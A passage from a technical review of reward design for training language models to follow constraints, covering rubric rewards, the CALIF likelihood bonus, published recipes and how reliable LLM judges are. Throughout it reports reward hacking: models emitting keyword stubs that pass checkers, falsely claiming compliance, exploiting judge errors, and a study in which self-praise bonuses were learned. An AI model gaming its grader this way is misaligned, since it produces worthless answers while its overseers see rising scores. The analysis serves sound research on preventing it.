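A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, each worth some number of points. The judge usually checks all of them, with no checks done by code. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, give the example of a request to introduce reinforcement learning. A response gains 3 points for a complete, step-by-step structure and 6 for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward, and loses 7 for confusing the environment with the reward. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward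 is the total divided by the maximum positive score. If those three criteria were the whole rubric, a badly organised answer that explained all the elements would earn 6/9, or 0.67. If it also confused the environment with the reward, it would earn −0.11.

A model rarely produces a response that meets a long rubric by chance, so the researchers also put criteria into some of the prompts as hints. Within each group of responses, the first is generated with the most criteria in its prompt and the last with none, and the hints are gradually removed during training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rubric rewards alone raised IFEval from 71.0 to 75.1 and IFBench from 26.8 to 29.3. Adding the hints brought IFEval to 75.3 and IFBench to 31.0. The total IFBench gain was 4.2 points, compared with 16 from checkers alone in the run by Goldstein and colleagues, which seems to have used the same model.

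These rewards improve little beyond what the rubrics cover. Training only on medical rubrics lowered the same model's IFEval score by three points. In a separate test on medical prompts, randomly deleting half of each rubric's criteria lowered the score from 52.0 to 43.2, compared with 23.4 before training. The judging also takes considerable time. With an average of 11.5 criteria per rubric, each training step needed 5,888 judge calls, which took about half of the step's time.

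AdvancedIF also comes with a rubric-based training method. Goldstein and colleagues write that the method's gains carried over to other instruction-following benchmarks, but that its developers have not released the training data, rubric generator, judge or training code. This makes the results hard for others to check.

### A bonus for plausible answers

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) is the method Yoon and colleagues built on their Bayesian argument that checker-only training leaves out how likely a response would be without the constraint. It needs no judge, reward model or rubric. Before training starts, the frozen base policy produces two reference answers for each prompt:

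1. It answers the full prompt, with the request and the constraints. This answer is $y_0$.
2. It answers the request alone. This answer is $y_1$.
3. It then scores both as replies to the request alone, by the average log probability per token. These scores are $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$.

During training, the base policy scores every new response $y$ in the same way, which gives $\ell$. With V as the share of constraints met, the reward is

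$$r = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[V > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The lower bound represents how well the base policy kept to the request while trying to follow the constraint. A response below it still gets credit for compliance but no bonus. The upper bound represents a natural answer written without the constraint. Text more probable than that is suspicious, so it earns nothing, even if it passes every check.

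For the earlier prompt about relativistic speed, the base policy's answer with emojis scored −1.25, which serves as the lower bound here. If its answer without the constraint scored −0.70, that would be the upper bound. The checker-trained answer, at −5.05, would get no bonus, and the CALIF-trained model's answer, at −0.84, would get one. A sentence repeated fifty times might score −0.1 and would earn 0 because it is above the upper bound.

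Each bound comes from a single sample, so the bounds are noisy. If the base policy ignores a constraint, its two answers are effectively two draws from the same distribution, and $\ell_0$ will be higher than $\ell_1$ about half the time. When it is, no response can earn the bonus, and CALIF falls back to the checker reward with a ceiling. A good, compliant answer that is slightly more probable than $y_1$ then gets the same 0 as a failure. Yoon and colleagues tested the effect of this noise by drawing eight samples of each kind and rebuilding the bounds from confidence intervals around the averages. A narrower window and a wider one both gave results close to the original, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the particular samples.

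The extra computation is small. The base policy is already in memory for the drift penalty, and one pass over a finished response takes far less time than generating a written grade.

### What CALIF kept and what it gave up

Yoon and colleagues trained five set-ups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and Tulu 3 8B. The table gives average IFBench results.

| | Constraint Satisfaction | Response Quality |
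|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checkers alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

With CALIF, quality ended slightly above where it started, and compliance rose by 7.66 points, or 43% of the 17.95-point gain from checkers alone. Part of the gain that CALIF missed was probably worthless, because newly passed prompts lost far more quality under checkers alone than under CALIF. On the prompt that asked for definitions of four musical forms, the checker-trained model returned only the four names. The CALIF-trained model put "!?!?" before each name and added a short definition, which passed the check and scored 6.

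A direct comparison supports using the quality scores. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare CALIF responses with checker-only responses, showing it each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the two verdicts agreed. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222.

The tests with written criteria (AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench) give nine scores for each of the five models, or 45 scores. CALIF beat the untrained model on 40 of them, and training on checkers alone beat it on 14. Three of the five scores CALIF didn't improve are for Utility, the ComplexBench measure of whether answers are useful and factually correct. Averaged over the five set-ups, Utility was 57.7 before training, 51.4 after training on checkers alone and 57.6 after CALIF. CALIF therefore prevents the drop but doesn't make answers more useful.

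The method couldn't be expected to do more, since its standard for a good reply is the base policy itself, which can assign high probability to a false reply. The judge gave a 7 to the CALIF-trained model's text on relativistic speed, which attributes the slowing of time to the formula for adding velocities, though that formula describes something else. This is the sort of sentence to which a small model assigns high probability. The upper bound also assumes that the base policy answers plain requests well, which is doubtful for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

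### Why the bonus needs two limits

The simplest way to reward plausible text is to give higher rewards for higher likelihood. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with thinking turned off, giving each response with V above 0 a bonus of $0.1 \cdot e^{\ell}$. The table compares this method with CALIF and with versions of CALIF with only one bound. The log-likelihood column gives the average of $\ell$, and length is in tokens.

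| Reward | Constraint Satisfaction | Response Quality | Log-likelihood | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

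The growing bonus produced the worst answers because of the repetition mentioned earlier. Responses more than tripled in length, and only 18% of their two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71% before training. A typical response would have received a bonus of only about 0.02 before training and 0.05 after, but GRPO enlarges small differences whenever the checker verdicts tie.

Without the lower bound, any improbable text that passes a check gets the bonus, while text above the upper bound gets nothing. This pushes the model towards stubs even more than checkers alone do, and the model trained this way gave the shortest responses in the table.

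Removing the upper bound did much less harm. The bonus is then fixed, so a response gains nothing by being more probable than the lower bound requires. Some repetition still appeared, presumably because it is a safe way to stay above that bound, and quality fell by about half a point. The fixed bonus therefore prevents most of the inflation by itself, and the upper bound prevents the rest.

In the same rows, dropping CALIF's ceiling recovers only 1.9 points of Constraint Satisfaction, while dropping its lower bound recovers 14.2, back to the level of checkers alone. So nearly all of CALIF's shortfall in compliance comes from requiring plausible text, which also protects quality. On this model, CALIF kept only about a third of the checker-only gain.

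### Compared with a drift penalty and with judges

Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the base policy takes less compute than CALIF. Yoon and colleagues tried seven strengths, from 0 to 0.05, on the same small model. A penalty strong enough to restore quality fully also suppressed honest compliance, leaving a gain of only 0.8 points. At about the same quality, CALIF gained 6.6 points, probably because it scores the response against the request alone and never lowers the reward because a response is less probable than the lower bound.

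CALIF improved compliance at every bonus size in the sweep described earlier, although larger bonuses gave smaller gains. It also worked without the drift penalty, so the penalty wasn't what preserved quality.

The comparison with judges is closer. In two of the five set-ups, Yoon and colleagues also trained with bonuses from LLM judges, as described in the previous section. CALIF had higher Constraint Satisfaction than both judge versions, by 1.7 to 2.9 points on Tulu 3 and 2.3 to 4.0 points on Qwen3-4B with thinking. Its Response Quality was 5.23 on Tulu 3, between the two judge runs, and 4.95 on Qwen3-4B, about 0.3 below both. CALIF's scores are easier to trust because, unlike the judge runs, it was not trained on the test's grading instructions.

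Utility is therefore a fairer test, and on it CALIF beat the better judge run by 0.9 points with Tulu 3 (58.60) and by 0.2 with Qwen3-4B (63.16). CALIF beat both judge runs on ten of the 11 scores with Tulu 3 and on seven with Qwen3-4B.

These margins are small and come from single training runs with an untuned judge bonus. Like the judges' grades, CALIF's score doesn't account for the constraints. But its lower bound comes from an answer the base policy wrote under those constraints, so if trying to comply made that answer odd, the threshold for the bonus drops accordingly, which doesn't happen when a judge uses one cut-off for every prompt.

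## Weights and gates in published training recipes

The runs described so far compared rewards, mostly on small models. Developers who release their models openly face the same choices and usually publish a technical report on the training. These reports mostly describe training one model on both constraint prompts, rewarded by a checker, and chat prompts, rewarded by a quality score, instead of combining the two rewards with a gate or a weighted sum.

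### Ten points for a passed check

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave correct responses a reward of 10 and all others 0. They chose 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further. A response to a prompt with a constraint counted as correct if it passed the check. Of the 29,946 training prompts, half carried constraints of the IFEval types and the other half came from two sets of mathematics problems, so none asked for ordinary conversation.

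Lambert and colleagues trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and reinforces responses that do better than predicted, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. The team also normalised the advantages, so multiplying every reward by a constant would change little. The 10 therefore matters only relative to the other two terms.

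Tulu 3 penalized drift from the base policy with a strength of 0.05 for its final 8-billion-parameter model. At that strength, the 10 points for a passed check offset a difference of 200 in total log probability. In the runs of Yoon and colleagues, a full checker reward offset a difference of 1,000, so Tulu 3's penalty was five times stronger relative to the reward. The penalty was still mild, because drift in the pilot runs on constraint prompts stayed below roughly 25, which at a strength of 0.05 would subtract about 1.25 points.

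The other was a penalty of 10 for a response that reached the token limit without ending. A keyword list that passes the check but never ends would earn 0 at best. The penalty deters endless padding but not very short replies, since a one-word reply ends properly.

### The experiment with reward-model scores

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's verdict. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at six drift penalty strengths from 0.1 to 0.001. The verdict alone gave better GSM8K results. They advise against adding the score, which also made the results noisier, especially the average over all their benchmarks.

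That advice fits mathematics better than it fits constraints. On a GSM8K problem, the reward model mostly adds a preference for how the solution reads, which can raise the reward of a polished wrong solution relative to a terse correct one. On a constraint prompt, it would score the response quality that the checker does not measure. The experiment did not cover constraint prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues later tried a reward model on them, using a cut-off instead of adding the raw score.

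The final Tulu 3 recipe uses a reward model only to initialize the value model. In the pilot runs, this gave the best GSM8K score and higher averages than initializing from the DPO checkpoint. The value model predicts the reward but doesn't change it, so a response that is just a list of keywords still earns 10 points if it passes the check.

The choice of when to stop training was the main protection for the rest of the model's behaviour. The researchers tested the 8B model every 100 steps and chose the checkpoint with the best overall results on IFEval and MATH. At every model size, they used a checkpoint from before the end of the run. Some 8B runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, against 82.4 for the released model, but did worse on other benchmarks. In the pilots, more drift usually came with a lower average score.

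Stopping training early is a crude substitute for a quality score. It limits everything the model learns, so it reduces genuine gains in following constraints as well as shortcuts. It also guards only against declines that the developer measures. Tulu 3's evaluation included IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, but neither grades the quality of the answer to a request that includes a constraint.

### Mixing tasks is not combining rewards

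OLMo 3, Ai2's successor to these models, added graded conversation to the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues describe its reinforcement learning prompts as covering "both verifiable and non-verifiable domains", and say the approach extends earlier OLMo training to code and general chat. For a side experiment called RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, Ai2 released separate datasets for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general requests, along with a model trained on each and another trained on a mix. That mix combines separate sets of prompts for instruction following and general chat.

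Combining rewards changes the reward for each response, whereas mixing tasks changes which prompts the model trains on. Suppose a constraint prompt asks what a piece of code does, and the model samples four responses. The word "config" and a full explanation both pass the check, and the other two responses fail. With the checker alone, GRPO gives each passing response an advantage of +1 and each failing response −1.

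Adding chat prompts to the batch, graded by a perfect judge, doesn't change the advantages on the constraint prompt, because GRPO compares each response only with others for the same prompt. "Config" still gets +1. If the developer instead multiplies the checker's verdict on that prompt by a quality score, and the scores are 0.1 for "config" and 0.8 for the explanation, "config" falls to −0.37 and the explanation rises to +1.72.

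Mixing can still help because all tasks train the same network. Chat prompts reinforce full, relevant answers, and this may partly carry over to prompts with constraints. The earlier AlpacaEval results for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 suggest that mixing at least preserves response quality in ordinary conversation.

But a sentence such as "use no commas" is easy to recognise, and a model can learn to answer prompts that contain such a sentence differently from those that don't. Grades fell on IFBench prompts in OLMo 3's checkpoint pairs, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

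Mixing tasks in one run also sets an implicit weight for each task. GRPO's normalisation cancels differences in reward scale between tasks, so a task's weight depends mostly on its share of the prompts. A run with nine chat prompts for every constraint prompt will change less in response to the checker than an even mixture will. On the constraint prompts, though, "config" still scores as well as the explanation.

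### Separate rewards at NVIDIA and StepFun

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models go furthest in mixing tasks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning run that trains on many environments together, each a set of tasks with its own grader. They cover instruction following, chat, mathematics, competitive coding, software engineering, search and tool use. For a larger model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 21 environments and 37 datasets, and adds instruction-following prompts that pose several challenges at once. An even split would give each environment about 5% of the prompts, though the real shares probably differ. A flaw in one grader has less effect on the whole model when 20 others reward different behavior.

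*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model against learned human preferences, as a separate part of post-training from the multi-environment run. A separate stage gives developers another chance to repair damage to response quality, but it can improve constrained answers only if its prompts include constraints. If they don't, the model may keep writing keyword lists on the prompts where a checker used to reward them.

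As evidence for the mixed run, NVIDIA reports that scores on many reasoning and agentic benchmarks rose steadily during training. This shows that the tasks can be trained together without ruining each other's results, but not how well the model answers requests that come with a word limit. NVIDIA has released most of the environments, so other developers can at least inspect the graders and retrain with a changed one.

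According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun uses separate graders for different kinds of task. Rule-based checkers grade logic, instruction following and code, and model-based verifiers grade science and mathematics. For tasks no program can check, a generative reward model (one that writes out its judgement) compares each response with a fixed reference answer, and the reward reflects the model's confidence that the response is better. StepFun lowers that confidence for excessive length, which makes the length penalty part of the quality score. The company says this kept responses from growing longer during training.

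This guards against padding when a reward model grades the response. Responses to constraint prompts are graded by rules instead, so filler can still earn reward when a prompt demands 900 words.

### Kimi K2's check for false claims

Moonshot AI used several graders in the instruction-following training of Kimi K2 (July 2025). Code checked constraints such as length, and an LLM judge checked those that needed a closer reading. Another layer, which Moonshot calls a hack-check, flagged false claims that an instruction had been followed.

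*VerIF* provides some support for checking hard constraints with code and soft ones with an LLM judge. In tests on pairs of responses, this combination identified the response that followed the instruction better much more reliably than code alone or a judge alone. The hack-check is still useful because an LLM judge may accept a claim such as "As requested, this explanation is suitable for beginners", which a script that counts words ignores.

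However, the check catches only false claims. It would not flag "Config", which makes no claim, or the checker-trained answer about relativistic speed, whose claim that every sentence ends with an emoji was true.

Moonshot has not disclosed how it combines the verdicts into one number. The hack-check might cancel the reward, reduce it, or only remove examples from the batch, and these options would have quite different effects. If it cancels the reward, it works like IntentCheck in that a judge can veto a passed check, but the judge assesses honesty about constraints instead of the answer.

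For creative writing and open questions, Moonshot used a copy of Kimi K2 as a critic during training. The critic compared pairs of responses against rubrics, including some written to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot also kept updating the critic during training with responses to prompts that have verifiable rewards. The checker's results therefore help train the critic and can affect quality scores even on prompts the checker doesn't score.

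Moonshot aimed to ground the critic's judgments in results that a program can confirm. This is sensible for mathematics, because a correct solution is better than an incorrect one. But the same verifiable collection includes constraint prompts, which could teach the critic a bad preference. If it learns that "config" beats a full explanation that uses one word six times, it will apply that preference when grading ordinary answers. Moonshot doesn't specify which verifiable prompts it used for the critic's updates, so this is a possible problem rather than a known one.

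Other parts of the recipe limit the damage a poor reward can do. Moonshot set a token budget for each type of task, then cut off and penalised responses that exceeded it. It also added a loss term that trains the model directly on hand-picked, high-quality examples, so that the model doesn't forget them during reinforcement learning. These examples could include good answers to constrained requests, which would train the model to write such answers without relying on a checker.

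### Rules that grade the same response twice

The Chinese developer Z.ai comes closer to combining signals on one response in its models for images and text. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes content graders for each domain and separate rule-based and model-based checks on format and style. A reward model also scores the final answer for fluency and how well it follows the instructions.

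This reward model might penalize the flower-shop answer, since a string of bold keywords should lose points for fluency. It probably wouldn't penalize a short, grammatical evasion. It also scores compliance, which the rules already measure, so compliance gets extra weight. Goldstein and colleagues made a similar objection to general reward models.

As its other safeguard, Z.ai recommends writing unit tests of the reward for each domain, modelled on the kind of output that domain produces, and revising the reward until it passes them. These tests take almost no computing and would suit constraint training well. A developer could collect twenty known shortcuts, pair each with an honest answer to the same prompt, and start training only once the reward ranks the honest answer higher in every pair, which a checker-only reward would fail to do.

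*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives the most explicit numbers, from five runs on a released NVIDIA model, including one on constraints and one on tool use. All five subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 0.25 stays 0.25 in every group. None has a drift penalty.

The tool-use reward is normally the share c of required criteria that the model met, less a term for forbidden content. If the model breaks a rule about changing the outside world, or causes a side effect nobody asked for, the reward becomes

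$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25$$

A model that completes the whole job but causes a side effect gets 0, about the same as one that did nothing and caused no side effects. A model that meets half of the criteria and causes the side effect gets −0.125. An attempt to reach the environment's backend or to inject instructions gets −0.25, regardless of how much work the model completed.

This rule works like a gate, except that after a violation, doing the task better still gives a higher reward. It could apply to constraints if failing to answer the request replaced the side effect. In the earlier group of four responses, with a quality cut-off of 0.5, the keyword list would get 0, the full answer that passes the check would get 1, the full answer that fails would get 0 and the off-topic reply would get −0.25. After subtracting the mean of about 0.19, only the full answer that passes has a positive advantage.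 Nobody seems to have tried this on constraint prompts, and it would depend on a judge's verdict, whereas the tool-use rule depends on what the model did.

The constraints run uses a different adjustment, which penalizes length. A response at or below its group's mean reward starts to lose reward once it passes 32,768 tokens, and the loss grows to 0.25 over the next 16,384 tokens. The paper presents this as a penalty on long failed responses. As written, it also applies to long successful responses when every response in the group gets the same reward, since all of them are then at the mean.

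The adjustment saves compute and discourages a model from rambling when it can't meet the constraints. It doesn't discourage stubs, since a failing response scores better when it is short. Late in the run, before the checkpoint the paper reports on, the researchers added another small term for a response's length relative to its group.

### Specialists and distillation

DeepSeek's recent recipe no longer combines constraint checks and quality scores in the reward. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model judging the quality of its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes for each judgement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor for which the company first trained specialists through fine-tuning and then GRPO, with prompts and rewards chosen for each domain. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation in place of the earlier stage that mixed all the tasks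 in one reinforcement learning run.

In on-policy distillation, the final model (the student) writes a response, and a trained specialist (the teacher) computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This step uses no reward, so there is no weight to set between a checker's 0 or 1 and a judge's grade. Each token also gets its own correction, unlike in GRPO.

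*Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot used reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on that work, says Moonshot distilled nine teachers into a single model, one for each domain at each of three effort levels.

Distillation avoids the conflict between reward scales, but developers still have to choose what to reward. If a teacher has learned to answer "config", it will give that word a high probability, and the student will learn to do the same. A developer could prevent this by sending constraint prompts to a teacher trained on combined rewards. Training a teacher on checkers alone could make the problem worse. If the general domain covers both chat and constraints, as seems likely for Kimi K3, the choice between mixing and combining comes up again when training the general-domain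 teacher.

Training separate teachers makes a bad reward easier to find. A developer can grade the constraint-trained teacher's answers before distilling it and, if the reward was bad, retrain only that teacher. If the developer found a bad reward in a mixed run, they would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the run.

### What a recipe is evidence of

A technical report is good evidence of what a developer did, but much weaker evidence that a given part was necessary, because developers seldom retrain a large model without it. Moonshot gives no results for Kimi K2 without the hack-check, so the check may have contributed a lot or nothing. Lambert and colleagues ran comparisons, but they based the reward of 10 on pilots they didn't follow up, and they tested a reward model only on mathematics.

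StepFun made similar comparisons. Replacing a standard mathematics checker with a model-based verifier raised scores by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps, and adding a component called MetaRM to the generative reward model raised scores on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3% over 200 steps. Both results support using better graders for those tasks, but neither comparison tested whether instruction following should have had its own quality score.

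The numbers are also hard to transfer between training setups. Tulu 3 used its 10 points in PPO with a drift penalty of 0.05. The Nemotron 3.5 Super runs used 0.25 in an update that never divides by the standard deviation, so that value would not have the same effect in a GRPO run. Several developers making the same choice is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's reports and reuse each other's methods.

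The table lists the main recipes by date. "Not disclosed" means the developer describes the reward but omits that detail, and a dash means the point is unresolved.

| Model | Date | Constraint signal | Quality signal | Combination rule and weights | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | November 2024 | Program: 10 for a pass, 0 otherwise | None in the reward | Constraint and mathematics prompts mixed evenly | Drift penalty of 0.05; penalty of 10 for unfinished responses; early checkpoint |
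| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Code for hard constraints, LLM judge for soft ones | The model's own pairwise rankings, on open-ended prompts | Separate prompts; weights not disclosed | Hack-check for false claims of compliance; token budgets |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | July 2025 | Rule-based and model-based checks of format and style | Reward model for compliance and fluency | Reward model added to the other graders; weights — | Unit tests of the reward in each domain |
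| OLMo 3 | December 2025 | Verifiable rewards | Non-verifiable rewards, with general chat in the mixture | Tasks mixed; weights — | — |
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | Rule-based checkers | Generative reward model, against a fixed reference | A separate reward for each kind of task; weights — | Length penalty inside the quality score |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | Instruction-following environment | — | 21 environments; weights — | — |
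| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | — | — | Specialists with their own rewards, then distillation | — |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | — | — | Nine teachers, then distillation | — |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, tool-use run | November 2026 | Prohibitions on side effects and tampering | Share c of required criteria met | A side effect changes the reward to 0.25c − 0.25 | −0.25 for tampering |

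## How reliable judges are as a training signal

Several of those recipes rely on an LLM judge or a reward model, but their reports seldom include its error rate. A judge's mistakes are harder to find than a checker's, which a developer can find by reading the code, and a model in training generates so many responses that some are likely to trigger them. Most measurements of judge error so far are of judges that decide whether a response meets a soft constraint, which is a different task from grading its quality.

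### Verdicts compared with human labels

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 200 cases, half with hard constraints from IFEval and half with soft constraints from CFBench. Three experts graded the responses blind, and a senior researcher settled serious disagreements. The experts agreed very closely on hard constraints (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and somewhat less on soft ones (0.78).

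The comparison measures each grader's precision, the share of the responses it passes that meet their constraints, and its recall, the share of violating responses it catches. Suppose 70 of 100 responses meet their constraints, and a judge passes all 70 but catches only 6 of the 30 that don't. It passes 94 responses in total, so its precision is 70/94, or 74.5%, and its recall is 6/30, or 20%. Passing every response would give a precision of 70%, so the judge's precision is only slightly better than with no judge at all.

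The invented judge is close to Qwen3-32B at checking soft constraints. The table gives the percentages measured when each judge checked a prompt's constraints either all together or one at a time.

| Grader | Hard: precision | Hard: violations caught | Soft: precision | Soft: violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker code | 96.0 | 81.2 | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, together | 86.0 | 65.7 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
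| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 85.8 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B, together | 80.7 | 44.1 | 78.2 | 33.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one at a time | 83.8 | 61.7 | 83.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, together | 76.5 | 30.6 | 74.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, one at a time | 82.6 | 59.3 | 83.5 | 54.7 |

Asking about one constraint at a time more than doubles the share of soft violations that Qwen3-32B catches. In the example, this corresponds to catching 16 of the 30 bad responses, which raises precision to 70 out of 84, or 83.3%. *VerIF* had QwQ-32B check all the soft constraints in one pass, and in that mode the model caught only a third of the violations here.

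The soft-constraint sample has only 100 cases. If about 30 of them were violations, a single case would move recall by about 3 points. The gap between 20.9% and 54.7% is too large to be noise, but the gap between QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B when they judge one constraint at a time could be noise.

The precision figures for hard constraints don't quite fit the usual definition. If the code caught 81.2% of violations with 96.0% precision, at most about 18% of the responses could have been violations. Qwen3-32B could then have a precision of 76.5% only if it rejected about half of the compliant responses, which is unlikely for a judge that lets most violations through. Zeng and colleagues also call the 96.0% an agreement rate with the human labels, which would make the numbers plausible. The recall figures are unaffected, and they matter more for training because a model can exploit only the bad responses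 that the judge passes.

### Ranking several responses

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a judge that is too lenient overall can still be useful if it ranks those responses correctly. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges do this on 842 instructions, with up to eight responses to each from a single model. Existing scripts checked the constraints they could, and 22 college students labelled the responses on the rest. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more.

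The score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a judge orders every pair correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it orders every pair backwards. Without ties, a τ of 0.285 means about 64% of pairs are in the right order. Judges either worked through a list of the constraints or compared whole responses without the list.

| Judge | τ with a list of constraints | τ without a list |
|---|---|---|
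| Human annotators | 0.755 | — |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | — |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.356 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Best dedicated reward model | — | 0.133 |

Even Gemini 3 Pro ranked fewer pairs correctly than people did, and the open models that developers can practically run during training did much worse. The main weakness was again spotting violations. Judges were least accurate on constraints about style or a social situation, and more accurate on numbers and formats, which code can often check anyway. They also did worse on responses from stronger models, which suggests that a judge becomes less reliable as the model it is training improves.

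Wen and colleagues removed pairs in which the responses differed markedly in style or writing quality, so that only compliance separated them. A reward model that scores general quality has little basis for choosing between such responses. The reward models' very poor results are a good reason not to use one in place of a checker. But they are weak evidence of how well a reward model does the job that Pyatkin and colleagues gave it, and they don't show that reward models can't tell a full answer from a list of keywords.

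Taking a majority vote over seven repeated verdicts raised GLM-4.6's τ from 0.422 to 0.484. Voting helped Qwen3-32B much less, raising its τ from 0.285 to 0.298. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so Qwen3-32B probably repeats many of its errors, and a model in training can learn to exploit repeated errors.

Wen and colleagues used 15 of these judges to pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, but didn't train a model with them. A judge's score on their benchmark predicted its success at this task better than its scores on older benchmarks did. For the judge in the *LIFT* training runs, the available figure is an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels (F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low).

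### Training on judged constraints

To see how these errors affect training, Zeng and colleagues split *VerIF*'s training prompts into those with hard constraints (22.3%) and those with soft ones. They trained models with GRPO on each part alone and on both together, using code to check the hard constraints and Qwen3-32B to judge the soft ones. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, three of which contain only hard constraints.

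| Starting model | Before training | Hard constraints only | Soft constraints only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Training on hard constraints alone gave better results than training on soft constraints alone for every model, with less than a quarter as many prompts and no judge. The advantage was much smaller on CFBench and FollowBench, the two benchmarks that include soft constraints. In the eight comparisons on those benchmarks, training on hard constraints scored higher in six, tied in one and scored lower in one, and it never led by more than 2 points. Training on hard constraints therefore seems to help with soft ones too, but most of the evidence for dropping soft constraints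 comes from tests of hard ones.

During training, the soft-only model earned about 4% more reward than the hard-only model, but it did about 2% worse on the tests. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that it exploited the judge. They may be right, but the two models trained on different prompts, and a judge that passes four-fifths of violations will give high rewards to any model, even an untrained one. A better test would be to have people label the soft-only model's responses from the start and end of training and see whether the share of undeserved passes rises.

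*VerIF* had reached the opposite conclusion with the same data, since its judge-only run beat its code-only run. Several differences could explain the conflict, but nobody has varied them one at a time. *VerIF* seems to have kept all the prompts when it switched off part of the reward, so many prompts gave the code-only run little to learn from. Zeng and colleagues removed the prompts their checkers couldn't grade. *VerIF* also averaged the two verdicts and started from a model with less training. Its judge, QwQ-32B, caught more violations than Qwen3-32B in the human comparison.

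### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Zeng and colleagues then measured how much false credit a model can receive in training before its performance suffers. While training on hard constraints, they gave each response full marks with probability p, regardless of the checker's result. Up to p = 10%, the model did no worse, and it did slightly better on IFEval. Above that, performance generally declined as p rose.

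The tolerance makes sense under GRPO because passing responses still receive more reward on average. A passing response receives 1, while a failing one averages 0.1 at p = 10% and 0.5 at p = 50%. The extra reward also goes to failing responses at random, so it doesn't favor any particular kind of failure. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a little noise may even help the model try new approaches.

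Comparing this with the judges' error rates requires counting the checker's own errors. If the checker misses 18.8% of violations, adding 10% false credit brings the total to about 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses 25.5% when judging one soft constraint at a time, which would be just within that range. Qwen3-32B misses 45.3% when judging them one at a time and 79.1% when judging them all together. The comparison is rough because the checker's error rate comes from only 100 cases, but it puts the judge used in these training runs well outside the range that did no harm.

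But judges don't make errors at random. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested errors that depend on what the response contains. They trained Qwen3-4B on *VerIF*'s data with a judge's score as the reward, and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or praise for the response itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, but didn't use it in training.

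In the runs where the model found the bonus, the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The next table shows the results on IFB Strict (apparently IFBench with the strict criterion) and Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares answers to difficult requests.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | IFB Strict | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
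| Judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

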